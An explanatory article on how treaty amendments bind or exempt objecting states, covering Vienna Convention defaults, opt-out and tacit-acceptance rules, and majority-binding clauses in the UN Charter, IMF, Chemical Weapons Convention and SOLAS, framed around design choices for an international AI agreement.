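# Binding states that object: treaty amendment and opt-out rules, and their legitimacy for international AI agreements

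## What happens by default when some parties reject a treaty amendment?

A treaty amendment is a change to a treaty's text that the parties intend to apply to all of them. If some parties reject it, the default under international law is that the amendment binds only the parties that agree to it, and the rest stay under the old text. Negotiators can write a different rule into the treaty, and some have let a majority change the obligations of every party, including those that object. Anyone drafting an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) has to choose among such rules before knowing what later amendments will contain.

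The default follows from the principle of consent. A state takes on a treaty obligation by agreeing to it, and must then perform it in good faith. Most of the general rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in 1980. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 11 lists the usual ways of consenting, including signature and ratification (a state's formal confirmation to the others that it accepts a treaty), and ends with "any other means if so agreed". That last phrase leaves room for treaties that count a party's silence as agreement.

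### Adoption, entry into force and coverage

Separate rules govern an amendment's adoption, entry into force, and coverage. Adoption is the vote or consensus that fixes the wording, but it does not yet bind any party. Entry into force makes the adopted text law for at least some parties, typically once enough of them have ratified it. Coverage is the set of parties that the amendment then binds.

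A government can lose control at one stage of the amendment process and keep it at another. The other parties may outvote it on the wording but leave it free to stay out. Or the treaty may require consensus for adoption, which gives every party a veto, but then let the amendment take effect even if a few governments that agreed at the conference fail to ratify it at home. Objecting states therefore include parties that vote against an amendment, formally reject it, or simply decline to ratify it.

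### The Vienna Convention, step by step

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement between them, and the drafters deliberately did not require all the parties to agree. *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), which governments used as the basis for the Convention, was the work of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. It explains that multilateral treaties had acquired so many parties that waiting for all of them to agree had become practically impossible. States had already avoided this problem in 1906, when they revised the 1864 Geneva convention on wounded soldiers and the new text replaced the old one only between the states that ratified it. Article 54 still requires every party's consent to end a treaty that has no termination rule of its own, because termination strips every party of all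 its rights under the treaty.

Article 39 applies the ordinary treaty-making rules to the adoption of amendments. Under Article 9, all the states drawing up a text must consent to it, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses a different rule. So even under the default rules, a state can be outvoted on an amendment's wording. The two thirds can also be a minority of the parties. If a treaty has 150 parties and 90 vote, 60 of them, or 40 percent of the parties, can adopt the text. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted a simple majority to be enough to set a conference's voting rule. Others replied that a simple majority could then give itself the power to adopt the whole treaty by simple majority, against the wishes of a large minority, and their view prevailed.

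Under Article 40, anyone who proposes to amend a multilateral treaty for all its parties must notify every contracting state, and each of those states may take part in deciding on the proposal and drafting the amendment. This right does not include a veto. The Commission conceded that groups of parties had often revised treaties without consulting the rest, but noted that the excluded states had sometimes protested. It derived a right to consultation from the duty to perform treaties in good faith, with a possible exception for cases such as an aggressor state.

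Under Article 24, a text enters into force in whatever way it specifies. If it specifies nothing, every negotiating state must first consent, so one holdout can block the amendment for everybody. Drafters can avoid this by setting a lower threshold.

By default, an amending agreement does not bind a party to the treaty that does not join it (Article 40(4)). Under Article 30(4)(b), the old text still governs relations between a state that joined the amendment and one that did not, because both are parties to that text. Unless it declares otherwise, a state that joins the treaty after the amendment has taken effect becomes a party to the amended text, and also to the old text in its dealings with states that did not join the amendment. The Commission chose that rule because it puts the largest number of states into treaty relations with one another.

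An amendment can thus have its own set of parties. The United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, as a separate entry with 173 parties.

A treaty's own amendment clause overrides all of these rules. Under Article 5, an international organisation's relevant rules also override them when states adopt a treaty within that organisation.

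### What the split does to a treaty

A treaty with six parties, A to F, creates treaty relations between 15 pairs of states (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If the parties adopt an amendment and only F does not accept it, F's five pairs remain under the old text and the other ten move to the new one. If E does not accept it either, only the six pairs among A, B, C and D move to the new text. The other nine remain under the old one, so a third of the parties keep three fifths of the treaty relations unchanged.

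In a large treaty, the share of pairs of parties that an amendment governs is roughly the square of the share of parties that accept it. If 70 percent of parties accept, the amendment governs only about half of the pairs. This count treats every pair as equally important, so it can understate the damage when even a single state that matters a great deal to the treaty refuses.

Applying an amendment only between pairs of states that accept it also works better for some treaties than others. Where obligations are reciprocal, as they can be in copyright, a state can give one partner the new treatment and another the old. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a special rapporteur on the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, called obligations "interdependent" if they make sense only when every other party performs too. His examples included disarmament, bans on particular weapons and closed fishing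 seasons. A state that has accepted a longer closed season cannot keep its boats in port for some parties and send them out for others. It keeps them in port, and the objecting states benefit from its restraint without matching it. In such a treaty, the pairs show which states may complain about a breach of the new rule, but reveal little about which states are actually restraining themselves.

Willing parties may also modify a treaty among themselves alone under Article 41. They may do so if the treaty permits it, or if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change neither affects the other parties' rights and obligations nor departs from a provision that the treaty as a whole depends on. The International Law Commission gave changes to the substantive provisions of a disarmament treaty as an example that fails these conditions, so two parties to a weapons ban may not exempt each other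 from it. The group normally has to notify the other parties beforehand.

### Leaving the treaty

Withdrawal is a party's lawful exit from the whole treaty, usually after a notice period. Under the default rules, a state that objects to an amendment has little need to withdraw, since it can decline the amendment and remain a party. Withdrawal becomes very important when a treaty lets a majority bind every party.

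Article 54 allows withdrawal in line with the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on withdrawal or termination, under Article 56 a party is presumed to have no right to leave unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Some members of the Commission thought that the nature of certain treaties, such as treaties of alliance, implies a right to leave. The majority held that a treaty's character could never be enough by itself, and the 1966 draft mentioned only the parties' intention. Governments added the nature of the treaty as a ground in the final text three years later.

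Under Article 44, a party that withdraws must also leave the entire treaty, not just the clause it dislikes, unless the treaty or the other parties allow something narrower. Under Article 43, it is still bound by any duty that applies independently of the treaty, for example under customary international law (rules that grow out of the general practice of states).

### How treaties replace the default

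Amendment clauses vary enormously, but on coverage most of them use one of a few devices.

Under an opt-in rule, which puts the Vienna default in writing, an amendment binds only the parties that expressly accept it. Under an opt-out rule, an amendment binds every party except those that object within a set period. This is called tacit acceptance, because the treaty treats a party's silence during that period as a yes. The International Law Commission cited the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, under which an amendment adopted by two thirds of a conference took effect for all parties except those that declared they did not adopt it.

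Under a binding majority rule, an amendment binds all parties once a set majority has accepted it, and no party may opt out. Some treaties soften this rule by requiring a double majority, which means the vote must pass overall and within each of two or more named groups of states, so that one group cannot outvote another.

Many treaties apply different amendment rules to different parts of the text. Changes to the main articles may need ratification, while an easier procedure governs changes to an annex, which holds lists, limits and technical detail. In an AI treaty, an annex might hold a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in AI training.

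Scholars of environmental treaties have sorted amendment rules into four families, based on two distinctions. A rule is "hard" if it keeps a single set of obligations for every party and "soft" if it lets obligations diverge. It is a "veto" or "majority" rule depending on how many states it takes to stop a change.

| Family | Typical adoption rule | Typical entry into force | Whom the amendment binds | Example |
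|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Unanimity or consensus | Every party accepts | All parties, each by its own consent | Arctic agreement on marine oil pollution: in force 120 days after the last party's notification |
| Soft Veto | Unanimity or consensus | A set share of parties accepts | Only the parties that do not stay out | International treaty on plant genetic resources: consensus, then ratification by two thirds |
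| Soft Majority | Qualified majority | A set share of parties accepts | Only the parties that do not stay out | UN climate convention: a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, then acceptance by three quarters |
| Hard Majority | Qualified majority | A set share accepts, or too few object | All parties, or all that remain after the others have had to leave | Agreement on the Global Crop Diversity Trust: in force for all once two thirds have ratified |

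The same device can belong to different families. An opt-out rule gives a Soft Veto if the parties must first adopt the amendment by consensus, and a Soft Majority if a vote is enough. Either way, an objecting state can stay in the treaty under the old text, but the difference is large for the other parties, because under a Soft Veto that state could have blocked the amendment for everyone. Soft Veto rules also let a government refuse quietly, by joining the consensus to escape pressure at the conference and then never ratifying.

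Only the Hard Majority family allows an amendment to bind a state without its consent. In the soft families, a state may be unable to control how the treaty changes, but it keeps control over its own obligations.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Losing a vote on an amendment does not by itself bind a state to it. Under the UN climate convention, a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment over a party's objection, but that party takes on no new obligations unless it later accepts the amendment. Complaints that a treaty body "imposed" something on a state often conflate three different positions.

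Under one type of amendment rule, a majority can bind a state that objects. The state must comply once the amendment takes effect, even if it voted no, refused to ratify and protested. It can lawfully avoid the new obligation only by withdrawing from the treaty, and it may not be able to withdraw in time. If the treaty requires twelve months' notice and the amendment takes effect six months after adoption, a state that gives notice on the day of adoption must still comply for six months. Defenders of such rules argue that by joining a treaty, a state gave prior consent to changes made under its amendment rule.

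Under an opt-out rule, a state that stays silent is bound by the amendment. If the objection period is twelve months, a government can avoid being bound by objecting in the eleventh month, but not after the deadline. Each state still controls its own obligations, but the majority no longer needs to collect ratifications, while a reluctant state has to notice the amendment, reach a decision and object in writing. This is harder for a foreign ministry with few staff.

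A treaty can also count silence as acceptance and let the silent states outvote those that object. The International Law Commission mentioned a convention on cross-border rail freight under which amendments take effect for all parties unless at least a third of them object. Under it, a state can object on time and in the proper form and still be bound by the amendment if too few others object.

Under the remaining rule, a state must either accept the amendment or leave the treaty. The International Tropical Timber Agreement works this way. Once enough timber-producing and timber-consuming members have accepted an amendment, the others have 90 days to ratify it or they cease to be parties. A state that refuses is not bound by the amendment, but it loses everything else the treaty gave it. How free the choice is depends on what each side stands to lose. A member with a large share of the trade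 may get the amendment rewritten by threatening to leave, whereas the others would probably be willing to continue without a small exporter that made the same threat.

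## Which treaties let a majority bind a state that votes against?

Few treaties let a majority bind a state that votes against, but several of the best-known ones do. These include the founding treaties of the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, has such a rule for some provisions. The Montreal Protocol has one for tightening limits on the ozone-depleting chemicals it already controls.

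| Rule | Who adopts the change | What makes it binding on all | Delay | What an objecting state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two thirds of the members of the General Assembly | Ratification by two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | None | Leave, though the Charter has no withdrawal clause |
| WHO Constitution, Article 73 | Two thirds of the Health Assembly, on a text circulated six months earlier | Acceptance by two thirds of members | None | Leave, though the Constitution has no withdrawal clause |
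| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two thirds of members present and voting | Acceptance by two thirds of members | None | Withdraw by written notice |
| IMF Articles of Agreement, Article XXVIII | Board of Governors, by a majority of votes cast | Acceptance by three fifths of members holding 85 percent of the votes | Three months, unless the IMF sets a shorter period | Withdraw at once by written notice |
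| Rome Statute, Article 121(4) and (6) | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of the parties | Ratification by seven eighths of the parties | One year | Withdraw with immediate effect, up to a year after entry into force |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of parties voting, with a majority of developing and of developed countries | The decision itself | Six months | Withdraw on a year's notice |

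The Montreal Protocol is the only treaty in the table under which the vote itself changes the law. Under the others, governments must also accept the amendment through their domestic procedures. An amendment can therefore still fail after a state has lost the vote, if too many of the states that supported it never complete those procedures.

### The UN, the WHO and the IAEA

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter (*Chapter XVIII*), an amendment binds every member once two thirds have voted for it and two thirds have ratified it. The UN has 193 members, so 129 could bind as many as 64 that voted against the amendment or refused to ratify it. But the amendment fails for everyone if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States refuses to ratify it.

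A permanent member of the UN Security Council can block an amendment to the UN Charter even if it loses the vote on adoption, because the amendment also needs its ratification. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against, while the UK and the US abstained. All four had ratified the change by 1965, but any one of them could have stopped it by not ratifying.

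As the United Nations (1968) recorded, that enlargement took the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Article 109, which deals with conferences to review the Charter, still had the old number, so the Assembly adopted a matching amendment in December 1965. It entered into force for all members on 12 June 1968. The United Nations lists 92 ratifications, including Algeria's, deposited in April 1969, ten months after the amendment became binding on it. The organisation had about 124 members in 1968, so the amendment bound roughly 30 that never ratified it. Few governments can have minded such a small correction, though, so it did not seriously test the rule.

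No single member of the WHO or the IAEA can veto an amendment. In both organisations, the main obstacle has been getting enough members to accept amendments after they are adopted. In 1965 the World Health Assembly adopted an amendment that would let it suspend or exclude members that deliberately practised racial discrimination. Sixty years later, the amendment still lacked the required acceptances from two thirds of members. The IAEA's General Conference voted in 1999 to enlarge the agency's Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43, but that amendment was still not in force a quarter of a century later. The WHO amendments that have taken effect include several enlargements of its Executive Board, which gave more countries a seat and took little from anyone.

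The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the San Francisco conference of 1945 approved a statement that a member need not stay if an amendment it had not agreed to and could not accept changed its rights and obligations. The conference that drafted the WHO Constitution in 1946 adopted a similar declaration. The IAEA Statute includes this right in its text. A member unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw by written notice, although it still owes its budget contribution for that year.

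### A vote at the IMF

Each IMF member's voting power depends mainly on its quota, the sum it contributes to the Fund. According to the IMF's table of special majorities, an amendment to its Articles of Agreement needs the approval of three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the total voting power. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, which govern the World Bank's main lending arm, set the same two requirements for amendments.

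A majority of IMF members cannot by itself alter the right to withdraw, the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent, or the rule that only a member can propose a new par value (an official exchange rate) for its currency. Every member must accept an amendment to any of these provisions.

An IMF amendment needs the support of three fifths of the 191 members, which means 115 of them. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*, published in October 2026, puts the US share of the votes at roughly 16 percent. If the share is 16.5 percent and every member except the US accepts an amendment, the 190 supporters easily meet the three-fifths requirement but hold only 83.5 percent of the votes. The amendment fails because it needs 85 percent.

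Suppose Ethiopia is the only IMF member to refuse an amendment. It has 4,459 votes, or 0.09 percent of the total, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. The other 190 members hold 99.91 percent, so the amendment passes and binds Ethiopia. Blocking it would take 77 members with Ethiopia's voting share. Together they would hold only about 7 percent of the votes, so they would block it by headcount alone.

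The result is the same at the World Bank. The Bank's *United States* page gives the US 16.05 percent of the votes in the main lending arm on 1 April 2026, leaving 83.95 percent for all other members. Afghanistan has 0.05 percent, according to the Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*.

The IMF has used its rule to bind members that had not accepted an amendment. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* lists two amendments that took effect in early 2011. The "voice and participation" amendment increased the basic votes that every member has regardless of its quota. When it took effect, 117 members with 85.04 percent of the votes had accepted it. The IMF then had 187 members, so the amendment also bound 70 that had not accepted it. One of them was Saudi Arabia, with 3.16 percent of the votes, although it had accepted the other amendment,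 which widened the Fund's authority to invest.

The dates in the two lists show that a different part of the test held back each amendment. The voice amendment was short of votes until 28 February 2011, when the Czech Republic accepted it and its 0.38 percent took the total past 85 percent. The investment amendment had passed 85 percent on 24 January but still needed more members. It reached the required three fifths on 16 February, when Gabon, with 0.08 percent of the votes, became the 113th member to accept. Requiring a set share of members can therefore make a very small state decisive, but only if the large ones have already agreed. The US, which then held 16.74 percent of the votes, had accepted both amendments in July 2009.

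A veto also gives a state less than full control. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews work by Leech from 2002, which found that US power in the IMF was much greater than its share of the votes, as measured by an index that estimates how often a member's votes would decide the outcome. Leech also found that the US index falls steeply as the required majority rises. A high threshold lets more coalitions block a decision, so the US can stop what it dislikes but has more trouble passing what it wants. In the 2011 lists, Japan, Germany and France together held 16.73 percent of the votes, enough to block an amendment too.

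The US has taken care to keep its veto. The IMF's original threshold was 80 percent, and members raised it to 85 in 1978, as the US share fell towards a fifth of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that the US let its share fall so that new countries could join, while reducing its financial commitment and protecting its veto over major decisions.

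The veto lets the US Congress delay a change for every member. Congress approved the IMF's 2010 reforms more than five years after the Board of Governors did, and its approval completed the required majority, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The reforms included an amendment on the make-up of the Fund's Executive Board, and this amendment entered into force in January 2016. The governors approved a later increase in quotas in December 2023, but it still needed Congress's approval in October 2026, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

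### Criminal law and ozone limits

The Rome Statute has different rules for institutional questions and for crimes. Under Article 121(4), most amendments bind all parties a year after seven eighths of them have ratified. In a court with 120 parties, 105 would have to ratify an amendment, so 16 could block it by not ratifying. In 2015 the parties adopted an amendment to delete Article 124, which had let a new party postpone the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Ten years later, far fewer than seven eighths had ratified it.

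Under Article 121(6) of the Rome Statute, a party that has not accepted such an amendment may withdraw with immediate effect, rather than after the usual year, if it gives notice within a year of the amendment's entry into force. A state that withdraws must still meet the obligations it incurred as a party.

Amendments to Articles 5 to 8, which list and define the crimes, follow an opt-in rule under Article 121(5) instead of the binding majority rule. If a party has not accepted an amendment, the Court may not exercise jurisdiction over the new crime when that party's nationals commit it or when it is committed on that party's territory. Governments were thus willing to let a very large majority change how the Court works, but not which crimes it could prosecute their citizens for.

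The Montreal Protocol goes further than any other treaty in the table. Under Article 2(9), the parties can "adjust" the limits and timetables for substances that the Protocol already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide for everyone, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the UN, the treaty's depositary, circulates it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Withdrawal takes a year, so a party that waits for the result cannot leave before the adjustment takes effect.

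The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adjusted its limits repeatedly, always by consensus. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a class of refrigerants, by ten years. This was costly for industry, unlike adding a seat to a board. But the parties cannot use adjustments to control new substances. To control hydrofluorocarbons, they needed the Kigali Amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

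A power to bind objecting states needs explicit wording. In *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, Malgosia Fitzmaurice (2023) contrasts Article 2(9) with the WHO's tobacco treaty. The tobacco treaty lets the conference of its parties take the decisions "necessary to promote its effective implementation", by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. She cites the legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski, who argues that this general language does not allow the conference to impose obligations on a party that votes against them. New obligations need a state's consent, and a state does not give that consent in advance by accepting a clause about implementation.

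Drafters also have to decide which parties to count. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires three quarters of the parties to accept an amendment before it takes effect. In 2011, as Fitzmaurice recounts, its conference agreed to count only the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted. Basel amendments bind only the states that accept them, but under a rule that lets a majority bind every party, the same choice could require an objecting state to comply years earlier.

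### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* contains two procedures for making changes, and some proposals for AI treaties borrow from them. Any party can veto an amendment to the treaty itself, but a majority can make technical changes to the annexes that bind every party.

To amend the main text, a party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention. The Director-General circulates the proposal to all the parties. Within 30 days, at least a third of them must support holding a special Amendment Conference, the only body that can consider the proposal. The conference directly follows a regular session unless those supporters ask for an earlier date, but it cannot take place less than 60 days after the proposal is circulated.

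An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is adopted if a majority of all the parties vote yes at an amendment conference and none votes no. It enters into force for every party 30 days after the last of the states that voted yes has ratified it. The Convention has 193 parties, so 97 could adopt and ratify an amendment that also binds the other 96, if those 96 abstained or did not attend. Any of the 96 could block the amendment with a no vote, but would have to attend to cast it. When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required American delegates to attend every amendment conference and vote yes or no.

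The procedure also gives each state that votes yes a second veto. If 96 of the 97 ratify and the last one does not, the amendment does not take effect for any state. A government can therefore block an amendment without being seen to oppose it by voting for it and then not ratifying it.

The simplified procedure for the annexes has five steps:

1. The Director-General circulates the proposal and, within 60 days of receiving it, evaluates its consequences for the Convention.
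2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 parties, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the change.
3. Each party then has 90 days to object to the recommendation. If nobody does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
4. If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus, and if that fails after a 24-hour pause, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.
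5. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

Under the Convention, an objection only sends the matter to the Conference, where the objecting state may be outvoted, whereas an opt-out rule would exempt that state. A defeated state can withdraw on 90 days' notice, soon enough to leave before the change takes effect. But it must declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and an addition to a list of chemicals would be an unusual basis for that claim.

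The simplified procedure covers only administrative and technical matters and changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains three schedules of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Schedule 1 carries the strictest controls. A party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. Adding a chemical to this schedule therefore restricts any state that makes it. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at another's facilities, from the simplified procedure. If parties disagree about whether a proposal is technical enough, the Conference decides that too, so a majority can determine which changes qualify for the procedure.

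### The first changes to Schedule 1

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its Annex on Chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the Convention took effect. In March 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that the Annex did not list. Canada, the Netherlands and the US proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 of the Annex, and the Executive Council recommended their proposal in January 2019. Russia proposed its own list.

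The three countries' proposal would have passed without a vote if no party had objected within 90 days. At least one party, apparently Russia, did object, so the matter went to the Conference. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, as Xinhua's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019) reported. It did so by consensus, after Russia had dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its list. The changes entered into force for all parties on 7 June 2020.

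The outcome looks like a bargain, since nobody had to vote and Russia got its own entries onto the schedule alongside those of Canada, the Netherlands and the US. The possibility of losing a two-thirds vote probably made holding out less attractive to Russia, but the other parties also had good reason to avoid a vote, because a ban on a nerve agent is worth more if Russia has agreed to it. The episode is evidence that a binding majority rule can push parties towards a deal, but it does not show whether a major military power would comply with a change that others had imposed on it.

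### How rare these rules are

The best count of amendment rules comes from environmental treaties. The study that sorted these rules into four families covered 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half of them, 335, had their own rules on amendment. These 335 contained 491 amendment procedures, because many treaties have a separate procedure for their annexes.

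More than half of the 491 procedures give every party a veto over adoption, and another 39 percent let a majority adopt an amendment but allow individual parties to stay out of it. Only 30, or 6 percent, belong to the Hard Majority family. In 14 of those 30, a state that refuses the amendment automatically ceases to be a party, as in the tropical timber agreement. The other 16, about 3 percent of the total, can bind a state that has neither consented nor left.

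Most of the 16 treaties let a majority bind the other parties only to limited changes. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, two thirds of the parties can bind the rest only if the amendment creates no new obligations. The scholars found just a few treaties that let a majority make important changes binding on everyone. The Convention on the International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates the charting of the seas, requires a two-thirds vote and ratification by two thirds of the parties. The treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires ratification by only a simple majority. The Abidjan Convention, on the coasts of West and Central Africa, requires no ratification.

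The scholars reported that the parties had never successfully amended any of these three treaties, but their data end in 2015. In November 2016, amendments to the hydrographic convention entered into force after two thirds of its members had approved them. The amendments reorganised the body that runs the organisation. This fits the pattern at the UN and the WHO, where states have mostly let majorities bind them on seats, votes and committees.

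Treaties that let a majority bind the minority have been amended fewer times, on average, than treaties that let a majority adopt an amendment and the minority opt out. Those with a Hard Majority procedure had an average of 1.4 amendments each, compared with 2.75 for those with an opt-out. These averages do not prove that an opt-out makes amendment easier, because the treaties differ in subject and size. Many of the opt-out procedures also apply to annexes, which parties have to update often anyway.

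### Do the rules expose small states and protect large ones?

In treaties on security and money, powerful states keep a veto over amendments that bind every party. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block a UN Charter amendment, even if all 188 states outside that group want it, and the US can block amendments at the IMF. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, lets a majority of its parties amend it for all of them, but that majority must include the US, the UK and the Soviet Union (now Russia). In 1991 non-nuclear states used the treaty's amendment clause to hold a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The US and the UK opposed the extension, so the other parties could not adopt it, however many were in favour.

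The WHO Constitution, the IAEA Statute, the Rome Statute and the Montreal Protocol do not fit the claim, because none of them gives a large state a special veto. The Montreal Protocol originally favoured the big industrial economies, because the 1987 text required the parties voting for an adjustment to account for at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances. In 1990 the parties replaced that test with the double majority, which gives developing countries a veto if most of them vote together. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a no vote from a small island state blocks an amendment to the main text, as a no vote from China would.

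Large states can protect themselves even where the amendment rule treats all states equally. They can stay out of the treaty, as the US, Russia, China and India have done with the Rome Statute. They can also threaten to leave, a threat that carries more weight when it comes from a large state. According to GZERO Media, the Trump administration has withdrawn the US from 66 international bodies but kept it in the IMF, which US votes make a useful instrument of American influence.

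The environmental data somewhat support the idea that powerful states avoid binding majority rules. On an index of inequality in the parties' economic size, where a higher number means greater inequality, the median was 0.30 for treaties without an amendment procedure and 0.23 for treaties with one. Among the treaties with a procedure, those that required every party's consent tended to have the most unequal membership. Treaties that included the US or Russia were more likely to require every party's consent and less likely to have Hard Majority rules.

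China's treaties were more likely than those of the other states in the comparison to let a majority adopt an amendment while allowing the minority to stay out. This may not reflect a Chinese preference. China had signed only 90 of the agreements, compared with an average of 174 for the other states, and it mostly joined large global treaties, which tend to have such rules whoever signs them. The treaties China joined had 102 parties on average, compared with 67 for those the other states joined.

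These are all correlations, and one does not fit well with the others. Treaties with Hard Majority rules were in some respects as unequal as those that gave every state a veto. The scholars suggest that a powerful state may accept a rule with no opt-out because its threat to leave then carries more weight in negotiations. If so, a binding majority rule can favour a powerful state without giving it any special votes.

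Small states can block an amendment only by acting together. At the IMF, 77 of them must decline to accept it, and at the UN, 65 must. A small state that objects alone can only comply or leave, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block a UN amendment by itself.

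## How can a state be bound by staying silent?

Tacit acceptance binds a state to an amendment if the state does not object before a deadline. Governments have used it most in shipping. The two main treaties that use it are the 1974 convention on the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers matters such as lifeboats, fire protection and radios, and MARPOL, which covers pollution from ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers both. By 2023 the parties had amended SOLAS 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times. Few governments could have put that many changes through their parliaments one at a time.

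### What was wrong with express acceptance

The previous version of SOLAS, from 1960, also bound some silent states. Under its amendment rule (a copy is held by the National Library of New Zealand), an amendment came into force for every party except those that rejected it, but only after two thirds of the parties had expressly accepted it, including two thirds of the governments on the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. A government's silence therefore counted against an amendment until enough others had accepted it, after which the silent government was bound too.

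Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force, mostly because governments were slow to accept them rather than opposed to them. A transport ministry that agreed with a new rule on fire doors, for example, still had to find time for it in the legislature, and faced no penalty if it never did. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined. An amendment needed 40 acceptances if the convention had 60 parties, but 60 if it had 90. In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included the amendments, but it did not enter into force until 1980.

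### From adoption to entry into force

Article VIII of the 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance, instead of refusal, of amendments to the technical rules, which make up nearly all of SOLAS. A proposal must circulate for at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties may take part, even those that are not IMO members. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can then adopt the amendment, as long as at least a third of all parties are present.

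The IMO sends the adopted text to every party, and the objection period begins. According to the text on i-law, a maritime law database, the period lasts two years unless a two-thirds majority chooses a different length of at least one year. The committee usually chooses a period close to the minimum.

Objecting states can block the amendment for everyone if they make up more than a third of the parties, or if their merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' internal volume). South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, which reprints Article VIII, gives both thresholds. SOLAS has about 168 parties, so 57 would have to object to reach the first threshold. A few states could reach the second. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone register around two fifths of the world's tonnage, because shipowners from other countries use their flags.

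If the objections fall short of both thresholds, the amendment enters into force for every party that did not object six months after the objection period ends. A party that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year after the amendment enters into force, or for longer if the parties allowed this when they adopted it.

In November 2014, for example, the committee adopted an amendment that requires exporters to verify the weight of a packed container before a ship loads it. The table compares the amendment's timeline with the shortest ones that SOLAS and MARPOL normally allow.

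| Step | SOLAS, earliest month | Container-weighing amendment | MARPOL annex, earliest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal circulates | −6 | May 2014 (month −6) | −6 |
| Adoption | 0 | November 2014 (month 0) | 0 |
| Objection period ends | 12 | January 2016 (month 13) | 10 |
| Entry into force | 18 | July 2016 (month 19) | 16 |
| One-year exemption ends | 30 | July 2017 (month 31) | No such exemption |

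New rules then came so quickly that shipowners and maritime authorities struggled to keep up, and the committee now tries to bring most SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years.

SOLAS allows tacit acceptance for technical rules, but requires express acceptance by two thirds of the parties for amendments to its articles or to Chapter I of its annex, which deals with surveys and certificates. These amendments, which include any change to the amendment procedure itself, bind only the parties that accept them.

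Article 16 of MARPOL works in much the same way, with a few differences. A third of the parties can block an amendment to an annex by objecting, whereas SOLAS requires more than a third. The objection period can be as short as ten months. But a MARPOL party can also notify the IMO, at any time before the amendment enters into force, that the amendment will bind it only with its express approval. A slow government therefore has at least 16 months to avoid being bound by its silence, and it doesn't have to say that it disagrees.

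### What an objecting state gains

A state that objects alone under SOLAS does not have to give reasons, and the old rule still applies to it, but its ships may have trouble in foreign ports. A ship carries certificates from the state whose flag it flies, and foreign ports normally accept them as proof that it meets the convention. Under Article VIII, parties that have accepted an amendment need not recognise an objecting state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. They must still recognise the certificates of a state that has only taken the temporary exemption, so a government does better to take the exemption than to object.

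MARPOL treats a state that objects to an amendment as a non-party for that amendment, and it requires parties to give the ships of non-parties no more favourable treatment than other ships. A tanker whose flag state has objected to a new pollution rule may therefore have to follow that rule in the ports of states that accepted it. The objection exempts the tanker mainly on the high seas and in the ports of other objecting states.

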